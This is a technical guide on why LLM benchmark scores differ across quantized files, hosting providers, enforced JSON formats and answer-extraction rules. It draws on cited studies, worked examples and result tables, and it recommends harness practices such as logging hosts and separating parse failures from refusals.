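The Qwen3-14B results are weak evidence that quantization damages programming ability and spares knowledge and math. The loss on HumanEval is only five of 164 programming problems, which could easily be noise. Mistral-7B improved on the same benchmark, and Verma treats its gains as noise because quantization shouldn't make a model better. However, the results are also too imprecise to rule out a loss of two or three points.

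"4-bit" is also an incomplete description, because two 4-bit files of the same model can differ in the quantization method, the sample text used to make them and the layers left at higher precision. An evaluator who has to quantize a local model should name the exact file and, if possible, test it against the original on some of the benchmark's development items. If the original doesn't fit in memory, the score applies only to the quantized file and may understate what the released model can do.

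### What goes wrong at hosts

Companies that host open-weight models make all these choices for their customers and add problems of their own. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, holding everything else constant and averaging four runs per host. It also ran GLM-4.6 on tau-bench's retail tasks. Scores differed between hosts for every model. The faults below explain part of the variation.

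| Fault | Hosts named | How it can show up in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests refused (rate limits) | Mainly Fireworks (via OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow | Error messages instead of replies |
| Empty or cut-off replies below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (via OpenRouter) | Short replies with no final answer |
| Lower token limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras | Many replies stop at the same length, below the requested limit |
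| Reasoning setting lost between router and host | Amazon Bedrock (via OpenRouter) | The same reasoning length at every effort level |

A few requests also ran past a ten-minute time limit. Epoch AI tried each question up to three times after an error and then counted it as wrong. This makes sense for rating hosts, because a customer who gets an error has no answer, but it would be misleading for rating models. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and 5% of its requests fail at random, it scores 76%, losing four points to errors it didn't cause. Epoch AI resolves nearly all errors before publishing scores on its public benchmarking hub, but the host experiment counted them as wrong answers, so its differences mix unreliable service with faulty deployment and don't show that any host used worse weights.

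Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. That is awkward for evaluators, who usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes August 2025 tests of gpt-oss-120b by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The firm ran the 2025 AIME problems 32 times at each host with reasoning effort set to high. The median score was 93.3% at each of six hosts, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

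Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's median rose to 93.3%, as did Groq's by 20 August, while Amazon's fell slightly to 80.0%. An evaluator who tested gpt-oss only through Azure in early August would have underestimated it by 13 points, and nothing in the replies would have shown that the setting had failed.

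*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models on a larger scale, using requests routed through AI Ping in the last three months of 2025. Hosts of the same model differed in speed, maximum input length and how they reported errors. Speed also changed in the weeks after a host added a model.

The error reports matter most for benchmark scores. Some hosts returned empty replies or error messages with the status code that means success. A harness that checks only the status code would record these as the model's answers and mark them wrong, so it should also check that each reply has content and isn't an error message. Li and colleagues did not measure the quality of the answers, so their study can't show how many points these faults take off a score. They also work for the company behind the router, which benefits if customers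 believe that the choice of host matters.

### Checking what an API serves

A model's name in an API request doesn't prove which weights produced the reply. Li and colleagues note that a host might quantize the model, fine-tune it, add safety filters, rewrite prompts or send some requests to a related model, all without changing the name. An evaluator can use several checks, each covering something different.

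**Dated model names.** Some developers offer both a general model name and one with a date or version number. The dated name is safer because the general one may later point to a new model. It identifies the version the developer intends to serve, but not the inference engine or the numerical precision.

Some APIs return a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the current serving setup, but many do not. If the code changes partway through a run, the evaluator can compare the results from before and after the change. If it stays the same, how strongly that suggests the setup didn't change depends on the provider's rule for updating the code.

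Pinning a host on a router prevents a score from mixing responses from different hosts, provided the evaluator also turns off fallbacks, which would otherwise send failed requests to another host. The chosen host can still change its software, so the harness should log which host answered each request.

**Repeated probes.** The evaluator can send the same small set of questions before, during and after the main run and compare the scores, reply lengths and reasoning-token counts. Requiring identical text would cause false alarms, since Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies to one prompt with the model unchanged. A small set will reveal only large changes, such as a reasoning setting that is no longer applied.

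**Developers' tests for hosts.** OpenAI publishes a compatibility test for gpt-oss that checks, among other things, whether a host has implemented tool calls correctly. Moonshot AI has a verifier for its Kimi K2 models that compares hosts' tool calls with those from its own API. Tool calls are worth testing because they depend on exact formatting, but a host can pass such a test and still run the model at lower precision. The developer's own API can also serve as a reference for answers, though Epoch AI notes that developers' APIs often have weaker data security than other hosts, which is a concern for private benchmarks.

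**Statistical tests of model identity.** For open-weight models, the evaluator can compare a host's replies with replies from the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the replies. For two replies *y* and *y*′ to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = number of positions *i* where *yᵢ* = *y*′*ᵢ*.

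The distance between the host and the reference is then

mean *k* within the reference + mean *k* within the host − 2 × mean *k* between the two.

Suppose two reference replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two host replies also match at 20, and a reference reply matches a host reply at 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sets of replies came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To see whether 12 could be chance, the evaluator pools the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 12 or more, the evaluator concludes that the host is serving something different.

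In simulations with 25 prompts, about ten replies per prompt and 50 tokens per reply, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a company recognize its own model's text.) The test was much worse at telling a 16-bit model from a 32-bit one. This is partly an advantage for an evaluator, because ordinary rounding differences between engines are unlikely to trigger a detection.

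Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and it flagged 11. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two flags would be expected by chance if every version had matched the reference, so most of the 11 probably did differ from it. Some were further from the reference than a different model would have been. But a flagged version doesn't necessarily give worse answers. A watermark, for instance, might change the wording without changing the benchmark score.

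The test also needs a local copy that works correctly, and the largest open-weight models don't fit on most evaluators' machines. If the local copy has a doubled start token, the test may flag a host that is serving the model correctly.

### What stays unknown for closed models

Outside evaluators don't have a closed model's weights, so they can compare the API's replies only with its own earlier replies. Gao and colleagues' test can also be used for this comparison, and can show that a service has changed. It can't show whether the developer updated the weights, quantized them, edited a hidden system prompt or installed a new engine. It also wouldn't detect a change made before the evaluator's first request.

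The evaluator also can't find out how much the engine contributes to a closed model's score. Pape and colleagues could tell that Ollama lowered the DeepSeek model's score by up to 16.6 points because they could run the same weights elsewhere. If a closed model's engine had a similar fault, customers would see only a weaker model. Developers have strong reasons to find such faults, so errors that large are probably rare, but smaller ones could last for months.

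These unknowns matter less in a comparison of systems, because customers get the service with its faults, at least until it changes. A researcher comparing the underlying models has to accept some uncertainty about the closed model that repeated runs cannot remove. Running the open-weight model in a second engine will show whether the lead depends on the first engine.

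## Asking for and enforcing a strict answer format

A harness has to find one answer in each reply, so evaluators usually ask for answers in a fixed format. This makes the answer easier to extract, but it can also change which answer the model gives, and some models lose far more accuracy than others.

### Five ways to get a readable answer

| Format | What it guarantees | Can hosted and local models get it in the same way? |
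|---|---|---|
| Free text | Nothing; the extractor has to search the whole reply | Yes |
| Marked final line, such as "Answer: C" | Nothing, but the answer is easy to find if the model complies | Yes, as ordinary prompt text |
| JSON requested in the prompt | Nothing; the model may add other text or leave out a field | Yes, as ordinary prompt text |
| JSON enforced by constrained decoding | A reply that fits the schema, if the model finishes it | Only in part; each service has its own software and rules |
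| Free answer, then a second request to reformat it | Whatever the second request guarantees | Yes, if the same model reformats every answer |

Enforcing JSON can produce many more valid replies than requesting it in the prompt. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) ran six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on three reasoning benchmarks. When the prompt requested JSON, 65.0% of the replies were valid. Enforcing JSON raised the share to 96.2%.

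Even when a format is enforced, a reply may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches the token limit, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide. OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures only that the reply is valid JSON, so the field that holds the answer may be missing. If the prompt doesn't also ask for JSON, the model may write whitespace until it runs out of tokens.

The second pass separates solving the problem from formatting the answer, but it requires another request and roughly twice the tokens. If each model reformats its own answers, a model that is bad at formatting still loses points. Using one model for all the reformatting avoids this, but any mistakes it makes affect every model's score. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) combine the two passes in one reply. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the engine enforces the format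 only after that. This requires control over decoding, so it is mainly an option for local runs.

### What the APIs and vLLM can enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic both enforce JSON schemas, which define the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may take. The two companies support different parts of the schema language.

OpenAI requires a schema's outermost element to be an object, every field to be mandatory and extra fields to be forbidden. A field can be optional only in the sense that it accepts `null`. The schema can set a minimum and maximum for a number or a pattern that a string must match. Claude also requires schemas to forbid extra fields, but according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, its schemas can't limit the size of a number or the length of a string.

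This matters for a benchmark like AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. A schema can enforce that range at OpenAI but not on Claude. Support also depends on where the evaluator buys access. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide lists structured outputs as available on the company's own API, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, but not on the current Claude in Amazon Bedrock service.

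vLLM can enforce other formats as well as JSON. Lee and colleagues used it with grammars for XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They could do the same with OpenAI's models, but the Anthropic and xAI models they tested supported only JSON. Enforcement also slows a local run somewhat. In Verma's tests on vLLM 0.23, it reduced throughput by between 5% and 21%.

The safest shared schema is small and uses only common features, such as required string fields and a list of permitted answers. The evaluator should send it to every endpoint before the main run and log the version actually sent. Anthropic's Python library, for example, transforms a schema before sending it, so the API may not receive the version in the harness's code.

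### How constrained decoding changes an answer

Before generation starts, the engine turns the schema into a rule for which tokens may come next at any point in the reply. Then it repeats four steps:

1. The model gives every token *t* in the vocabulary a probability P(*t*).
2. The engine checks which tokens the schema allows at this point.
3. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
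4. It picks a token from the new probabilities and adds it to the reply.

For an allowed token, the new probability is

P′(*t*) = P(*t*) / *Z*, where *Z* = sum of P over all allowed tokens.

Take the MemGPT question, whose correct answer is C, and suppose the schema allows only a single letter. With made-up probabilities, the first token of the reply might look like this:

| First token | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
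|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "A" | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "C" | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "B" | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| "D" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Without the mask, at temperature zero, the model writes "The" and explains how information moves between the memory stores. Suppose this leads it to answer C. With the mask, "The" is forbidden, *Z* is 0.10, and the most probable remaining token is "A", so the model answers A without any reasoning. That token may not stand for option A, since some of its 0.05 probability could come from sentences that start with the article "A". The mask applies to one token at a time, regardless of how the sentence would have continued.

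*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer if the schema permits that answer and the prompt, expected format and reasoning stay the same. At each token, the mask divides the answer's probability by *Z*, which is never more than one. In the example, the probability that the model immediately answers C rises from 3% to 30%.

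The example doesn't contradict the proof, because the mask also removes the reasoning, which the proof holds fixed. If the reasoning leads to C 85% of the time, the unmasked model sampled at temperature 1 is right 79.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.03). With the mask, it is right 30% of the time. In practice, it therefore matters whether the model can still reason before it has to answer.

### The 2024 dispute

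The argument over whether strict formats hurt models began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported a significant decline in reasoning under format restrictions. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software.

Kurt objected mainly that the free-text and JSON conditions used different prompts. For a task that required joining the last letters of four names, the JSON prompt contained the instruction that the model "must use the tool", but did not name a tool, mention JSON or describe the fields. Tam and colleagues had also used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers from free-text replies. On one set of recorded replies, accuracy was 57% when that model extracted the answers and 35% when a strict text pattern did.

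Kurt reran three tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, and the structured replies scored one to four points higher than the unstructured ones. The four-point gain on the last-letter task amounts to only about six of 150 questions, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection to the prompts is still valid. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the rebuttal compelling but still concluded that the harm can be real.

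### Does the request or the mask cause the loss?

Two studies from 2026 separate the effects of requesting and enforcing a format by testing three conditions: free text, JSON requested in the prompt, and JSON both requested and enforced. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much the request lowers performance, and comparing the last two shows how much the token mask that enforces the format does.

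Lee and colleagues conclude that requesting a format is the main cause of the accuracy loss. Accuracy averaged 61.5% with free text, 57.3% with a requested format and 55.7% with an enforced one across their six open-weight models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats. They found significant losses in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the request alone was enough to cause a loss.

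Verma reaches the opposite conclusion after testing three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five seeds each. The table includes Lee and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, the only model in both studies. Reasoning mode was off in both.

| Model and task | Study | Free text (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Verma | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
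| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | Verma | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Verma | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Lee and colleagues | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | Lee and colleagues | 63.1 | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | Lee and colleagues | 40.6 | 33.0 | 30.3 |

For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the format with a mask has a fairly consistent effect across the studies, lowering the score by 1.2 to 6.5 points. The effect of asking for the format is less consistent. It raises the score by 4.2 points on GSM8K but lowers it by 7.6 to 9.1 points on the other three benchmarks, which are harder. MATH-500, for example, consists of competition problems, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles with many clues.

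Lee and colleagues suggest that this pattern may arise because asking for a format tends to shorten the visible working. In about 110,000 paired replies, 71% of the structured ones were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median reply lost 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed the most. Shorter working probably does less harm on easy problems than on hard ones.

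Llama-3.1-8B's 25.3-point drop under the mask is harder to explain. Verma's chapter on the experiment doesn't show the schema, but it probably left room for intermediate steps, because Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% under the same schema and a model of that size could hardly do so without them. Llama may have written its steps before the JSON when the format was requested but not enforced, then gone straight to the answer when the mask prevented that. Comparing the lengths of its replies in the two conditions would test this.

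In experiments on ten open-weight models, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing the format usually helped slightly when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. On the last-letter task, with a free answer followed by JSON formatting, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 67.3% to 68.9%. But they counted unreadable answers as wrong, so enforcement could raise scores by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers even when the format was invalid, which removes most of that benefit.

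Nguyen and colleagues also restricted the content of the answer, for instance to exactly four letters, which raised scores by as much as 17.4%. An evaluator might well be able to impose such a limit on a local model but not on Claude, and the local model would then get help that Claude did not.

### How much the schema asks for

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested four closed models on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, varying the JSON schema requested in the prompt. The tests did not use constrained decoding. The answer-only schema had a single field, the light one added a field for reasoning, and the medium one asked for structured steps. The heavy schema also asked for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and its instructions were 1,774 characters long.

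| Model | Free text (%) | Answer only (%) | Light (%) | Medium (%) | Heavy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

The light schema barely lowered any model's score. Removing the reasoning field drastically lowered GPT-4o's score, and the heavy schema severely lowered the scores of three of the four models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 93.0% with the heavy schema, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the API, so the 93.0% is weak evidence that the model can handle heavy schemas.

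A 2,048-token output limit caused much of Claude Haiku 4.5's drop by cutting off 49% of its heavy-schema replies. In separate runs, increasing the limit to 8,192 raised its score from 52.5% to 84.0%, 4.7 points below free text. GPT-4o-mini's heavy-schema replies were never cut off, and a higher limit barely changed its score, so truncation can't explain its loss.

These results largely reconcile Fan's findings with those of Lee and colleagues, who saw no loss for Haiku 4.5 on MATH-500. Their schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, and their token limit was 8,192. Fan also found only small effects on GSM8K, where JSON changed scores by at most four points. This supports the view that difficult tasks and elaborate schemas cause more trouble than JSON syntax does.

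Forced tool calls can be worse than a schema. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free text and 10% when it had to reply with a tool call, because it wrote almost no intermediate steps in the call. In Hilbig's comparison, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to use a tool call, but the effect was probably much smaller because the tasks needed only short labels.

There is little evidence about the strongest models. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7's score on 133 AIME problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. With extended thinking on, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

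### A valid reply can still be wrong

Verma also tested tool calls, where a model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments. The questions and the checker came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Model | Valid calls, unenforced (%) | Valid calls, enforced (%) | Correct calls, unenforced (%) | Correct calls, enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 | 100 | 52.0 | 57.5 |
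| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 54.5 | 54.5 |

Enforcement made Qwen3-8B's calls valid, but accuracy rose about a third as much as the share of valid calls did. Verma suggests that most of the accuracy gain came from calls that already had the right content in an unreadable form. Enforcement changed nothing for the other two models, whose calls were always valid.

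The models differed more in how often they refrained from calling a function when none applied. Qwen3-8B refrained on 91.5% of these questions, Llama on 79.0% and Mistral on 46.0%. A schema that requires a call or an answer every time would hide this difference.

### Why an identical schema can favor API models

Recent API models seem to handle requested formats better than many open-weight ones. Lee and colleagues tested four API models. Requesting a format raised the average score of three of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but lowered that of the older GPT-5 nano by 5.2. Enforcing JSON also did no harm to the three newer models on average, which fits Anthropic's promise, in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, of enforcement "without any impact to model performance". Other enforced formats sometimes did harm. With enforced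 XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59.4 points, as the model filled the answer field with remarks about how to solve the problem.

The resulting bias can be large. Averaged over the three reasoning benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 led Qwen3-32B by 78.6% to 67.1% with free text and by 80.2% to 58.0% with enforced JSON, so its lead grew from 11.5 points to 22.2. Using the same schema for both models doesn't cancel out this bias, because the format affects each model differently.

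Reasoning before the visible reply can add to the bias. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra always reason first, so they can still work through the problem when the schema has only an answer field. A local model without a reasoning mode can do so only if the schema includes a field for the working. The T2S-Bench instruction to output only the final answer could treat models unequally in the same way.

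With enforced JSON, the open-weight Olmo 3.1 32B lost 2.5 points on average, slightly less than GPT-5 nano's 3.3, so not every open-weight model is at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues tested few API models, most of them small, and can't explain why the newer ones do better, though they suggest training on structured output as a possible reason.

Leaving the difference in can also be reasonable. When systems are compared for an application that needs JSON, the 22.2-point lead is the relevant one. But a benchmark presented as a measure of math or science should not lower a model's score for trouble with JSON.

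### A schema that leaves room for reasoning

For most benchmarks with a single answer, free reasoning followed by a marked final line is the best default. It works in the same way on every route and doesn't stop the model from reasoning. JSON is more useful when an answer has several parts. If an evaluator does need JSON for a multiple-choice question, this schema is a reasonable start:

```json
{
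  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "result": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["A", "B", "C", "D", "abstain"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The reasoning field must come first, because reasoning written after the answer can only justify it. OpenAI's API writes fields in the order the schema lists them, but some software sorts field names alphabetically, which would put a field called "answer" before "reasoning". The field names used here keep the reasoning first even when sorted.

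Two fields are enough. Extra fields for the approach, known values or confidence lengthen the reply and make the schema more like Fan's heavy version. Kurt's schema limited the reasoning to 250 characters, which may suit a four-letter puzzle but would cut off the reasoning on a hard problem. It's better to leave the reasoning field unlimited and rely on a generous output limit.

The "abstain" option gives the model a valid response when none of the choices fits or it can't answer. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to follow the schema, which can lead it to invent an answer when the input doesn't fit. Every model should get the option, and the prompt should explain how abstentions are scored. If abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and a model that abstains when unsure may score lower than one that guesses.

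The prompt should also describe the fields, even when the engine enforces them. Lee and colleagues left out the condition that enforced the fields without describing them, because it produced incoherent replies.

### Measuring what the format costs each model

The evaluator can measure the cost on development items by running each model in three conditions:

1. Free reasoning with a marked final line.
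2. The same task with JSON requested in the prompt.
3. Exactly the same prompt as in condition 2, with the schema enforced.

The score in condition 1 minus the score in condition 2 is the loss from requesting the format, and condition 2 minus condition 3 is the loss from enforcing it. If the schema asks for more than reasoning and an answer, a fourth condition should ask for the same content in ordinary prose. When Fan did this with Haiku 4.5, the longer instructions accounted for 8.0 points of the model's 36.2-point loss and the JSON format for the rest.

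To separate formatting errors from reasoning errors, the evaluator should accept any clearly stated answer in all three conditions and report the share of valid replies separately. Reasoning and output length settings must also match across conditions. In his first attempt, Verma left reasoning mode on in the free-text condition, and truncation cut Qwen3-8B's score to 27.2%.

Each model answers the same items in every condition, so the useful figures are how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If enforcement turns 14 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right on a 200-item test, the number of correct answers falls by 10, or five percentage points. If enforcement had no real effect, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

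If a local model loses five points to the format and a hosted one loses none, the format adds five points to the hosted model's lead. An evaluator comparing capability should then switch every model to free reasoning with a marked line, or to a second pass. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with the single-pass format and worsened it in two. Turning on reasoning improved accuracy in 43 but worsened it in 11, so it is a less reliable fix for local models that support it.

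## Reading answers and treating failures

Even when the prompt asks for the answer on a marked final line, some replies give it elsewhere or omit it. A harness therefore needs a rule for finding answers and another for scoring replies that have no answer. Either rule can change one model's score by tens of points while barely affecting another's.

### One reply, six extractors

Suppose a question asks what share of a class passed a test. The reference answer is 0.75, and the model replies:

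> 18 of the 24 students passed, so the answer is 18/24.
> Final answer: 3/4 of the class
> (The other 6 students failed.)

| Extractor | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker: the rest of the line after "Final answer:" | 3/4 of the class | Wrong, because the text is not "0.75" |
| Regular expression: the first whole number after "answer is" | 18 | Wrong |
| Last number in the reply | 6 | Wrong |
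| JSON parser | Nothing | Parse failure |
| Marker plus equivalence checker | 3/4, which equals 0.75 | Correct |
| Second model, asked for the final answer as a decimal | 0.75 | Correct |

A regular expression is a search pattern for text. An equivalence checker treats the model's answer and the reference answer as mathematical expressions and tests whether they have the same value, so it can accept 3/4, 0.75 and 75%. It needs another rule to choose which expression in the model's response to check.

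Harnesses often try several rules in turn to extract an answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) includes an extractor of this kind for multiple-choice questions. It looks for a line with "Answer:" and a letter, then for a line that is only a letter, then for a line that starts with one, and finally for any letter from A to D standing alone. The final step ignores case, so the article "a" in an ordinary sentence counts as option A.

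A low parse failure rate doesn't prove that the extractor works. The harness can count a parse failure when the extractor misses an answer, but if the extractor returns the wrong text, the result looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

### How far extraction alone moves scores

Verma saved Qwen3-8B's replies to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and scored the same text with three rules.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy (%) |
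|---|---|---|
| Look for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign; otherwise take the last number | 720 | 54.59 |
| Take the number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87 |
| Take the last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37 |

The loosest rule did worst because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. The marker rule missed replies that gave their final value elsewhere. The highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate, since the last number in a reply can match the reference by luck. Verma did not test an equivalence checker. The experiment shows only that the choice of rule matters, not which rule is right.

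Extraction can also change which model appears to be best. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation library called AuditKIT. In one test, three local models labeled the sentiment of 100 sentences. When the harness compared each whole reply with the label, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93%, Qwen2.5-14B 90% and Llama-2-13B 58%. After a regular expression extracted the labels, the scores were 93%, 96% and 91%. Qwen took the lead, and Llama-2's gap to Llama-3.1 shrank from 35 points to two. The remaining differences were not statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that Qwen is the best.

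The language of the prompt can also affect how often answer extraction fails. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, and tests models on its English and Korean questions. The prompts asked for the final answer inside a LaTeX box command. Extraction failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies and 13.33% of its English ones. The Korean figure is exactly the share of replies without a box, so the original extractor apparently accepted only boxed answers. An improved extractor that also recognized common Korean answer phrases cut the Korean failure rate to 1.14%.

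The overall ranking of the models hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.99 between the old and new scores. But with 15 models, it would still be 0.99 if one model moved two places, so it is a poor measure of how much any single model's position changed. Gemma-3-4B's position changed the most.

For a comparison of hosted and local models, the most worrying evidence comes from RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Its software computes three scores from the same replies and does not mark any of them as official. Exact match requires the reply to be the right letter alone, prefix match requires it to start with the right letter, and the third score uses a regular expression to find a letter in the reply. Berriche and colleagues ran the first two models in the table through hosted APIs and the others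 locally.

| Model | Exact match (%) | Prefix match (%) | Regular expression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads RedSage-Qwen3 by 79.7 points with exact match and by 5.3 with prefix match. The choice of rule barely changes the scores of the two hosted models or of Qwen3.6, a local model, but exact match would have made several other local models look far worse than they are.

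The 25.5% for gpt-oss is also misleading because the lenient rule made an obvious failure look like a believable low score. Guessing would give about 25% on four-option questions, so the regular expression was probably finding stray letters in replies without a usable answer. With repaired prompts and settings, the model scored between 80.5% and 90.2% on the benchmark's five tasks.

### When the reply contains no answer to find

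Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including RedSage-Bench. The audit covers 48,662 questions and ten models. Two are the hosted models, and the other eight are open-weight, four of them specialized in security. They rebuilt each benchmark's original pipeline and checked every stage for faults. They found 15 recurring types of fault, with at least two in every benchmark.

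Some of these faults stopped the model from answering. The prompt for CyberMetric ended with "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stood for the chosen letter. Gemma-4-31B copied the X on 404 of 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec-8B returned nothing on 490. They scored 4.0% and 1.0%. No extractor could have recovered the missing answers. In the repaired pipeline, whose prompt had no placeholder, the models scored 95.2% and 85.2%. On RedSage-Bench, the original settings ended a reply at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 during its reasoning. It scored zero, compared with 85.9% without the stop.

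The researchers then ran every model in a common harness with repaired prompts and settings, using GPT-5.4 to extract and grade the answers. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose on all eight benchmarks. On MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU, all four specialized models fell three to seven places. When the researchers resampled the questions, every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

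The common harness is not neutral, however. It helps most models, but it lowered Primus-Nemotron's score on MMLU-CS from 87% to 76%. Berriche and colleagues describe their harness as a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator.

To find out whether new replies or new extraction caused the changes in rank, they compared three sets of scores:

1. The original replies, scored with a regular expression.
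2. The new replies, scored with the same regular expression.
3. The new replies, scored by GPT-5.4.

Comparing sets 1 and 2 isolates the effect of generation, and comparing sets 2 and 3 isolates the effect of extraction. For ten models without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 165,

where *d* is the number of places each model moved. If two neighbors swap places, ρ is 0.99. Lower values mean more reordering.

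| Benchmark | ρ when only the replies change | ρ when only the extraction changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |

Generation changed the ranking more than extraction did on five of the eight benchmarks, so a better extractor alone would have left much of the problem in place. The split might have been different if the researchers had also tried GPT-5.4 on the original replies, because the repaired prompts left it less to correct. The MMLU-CS figures are also fragile because the benchmark has only 100 questions, so two or three answers can move a model several places.

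An evaluator who has saved the raw replies can correct a bad extraction rule in minutes, but must run the model again to fix a generation fault.

### Five outcomes to count separately

Every item should end up in exactly one of five categories, which the evaluator reports for each model.

| Outcome | How to recognize it | Retry? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | The extractor finds one answer in an allowed form | No |
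| Parse failure | The reply ended normally, but the extractor finds no answer | No; improve the extractor and rescore the saved replies of every model |
| Truncation | The reply stopped at the token limit | Not item by item; raise the limit and rerun all items |
| Refusal | The model declines, or a content filter blocks the request | No |
| API or network error | Timeout, error code, or an error message in place of a reply | Yes, with the identical request |

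A truncated reply should be counted as truncated even if the extractor finds an answer in it, because that answer may come from unfinished working. Refusals need their own category because hosted services may have content filters that a local run lacks. Berriche and colleagues had the filters switched off for both hosted models so that security questions would not trigger them. The filter should stay on if it is part of the product being compared.

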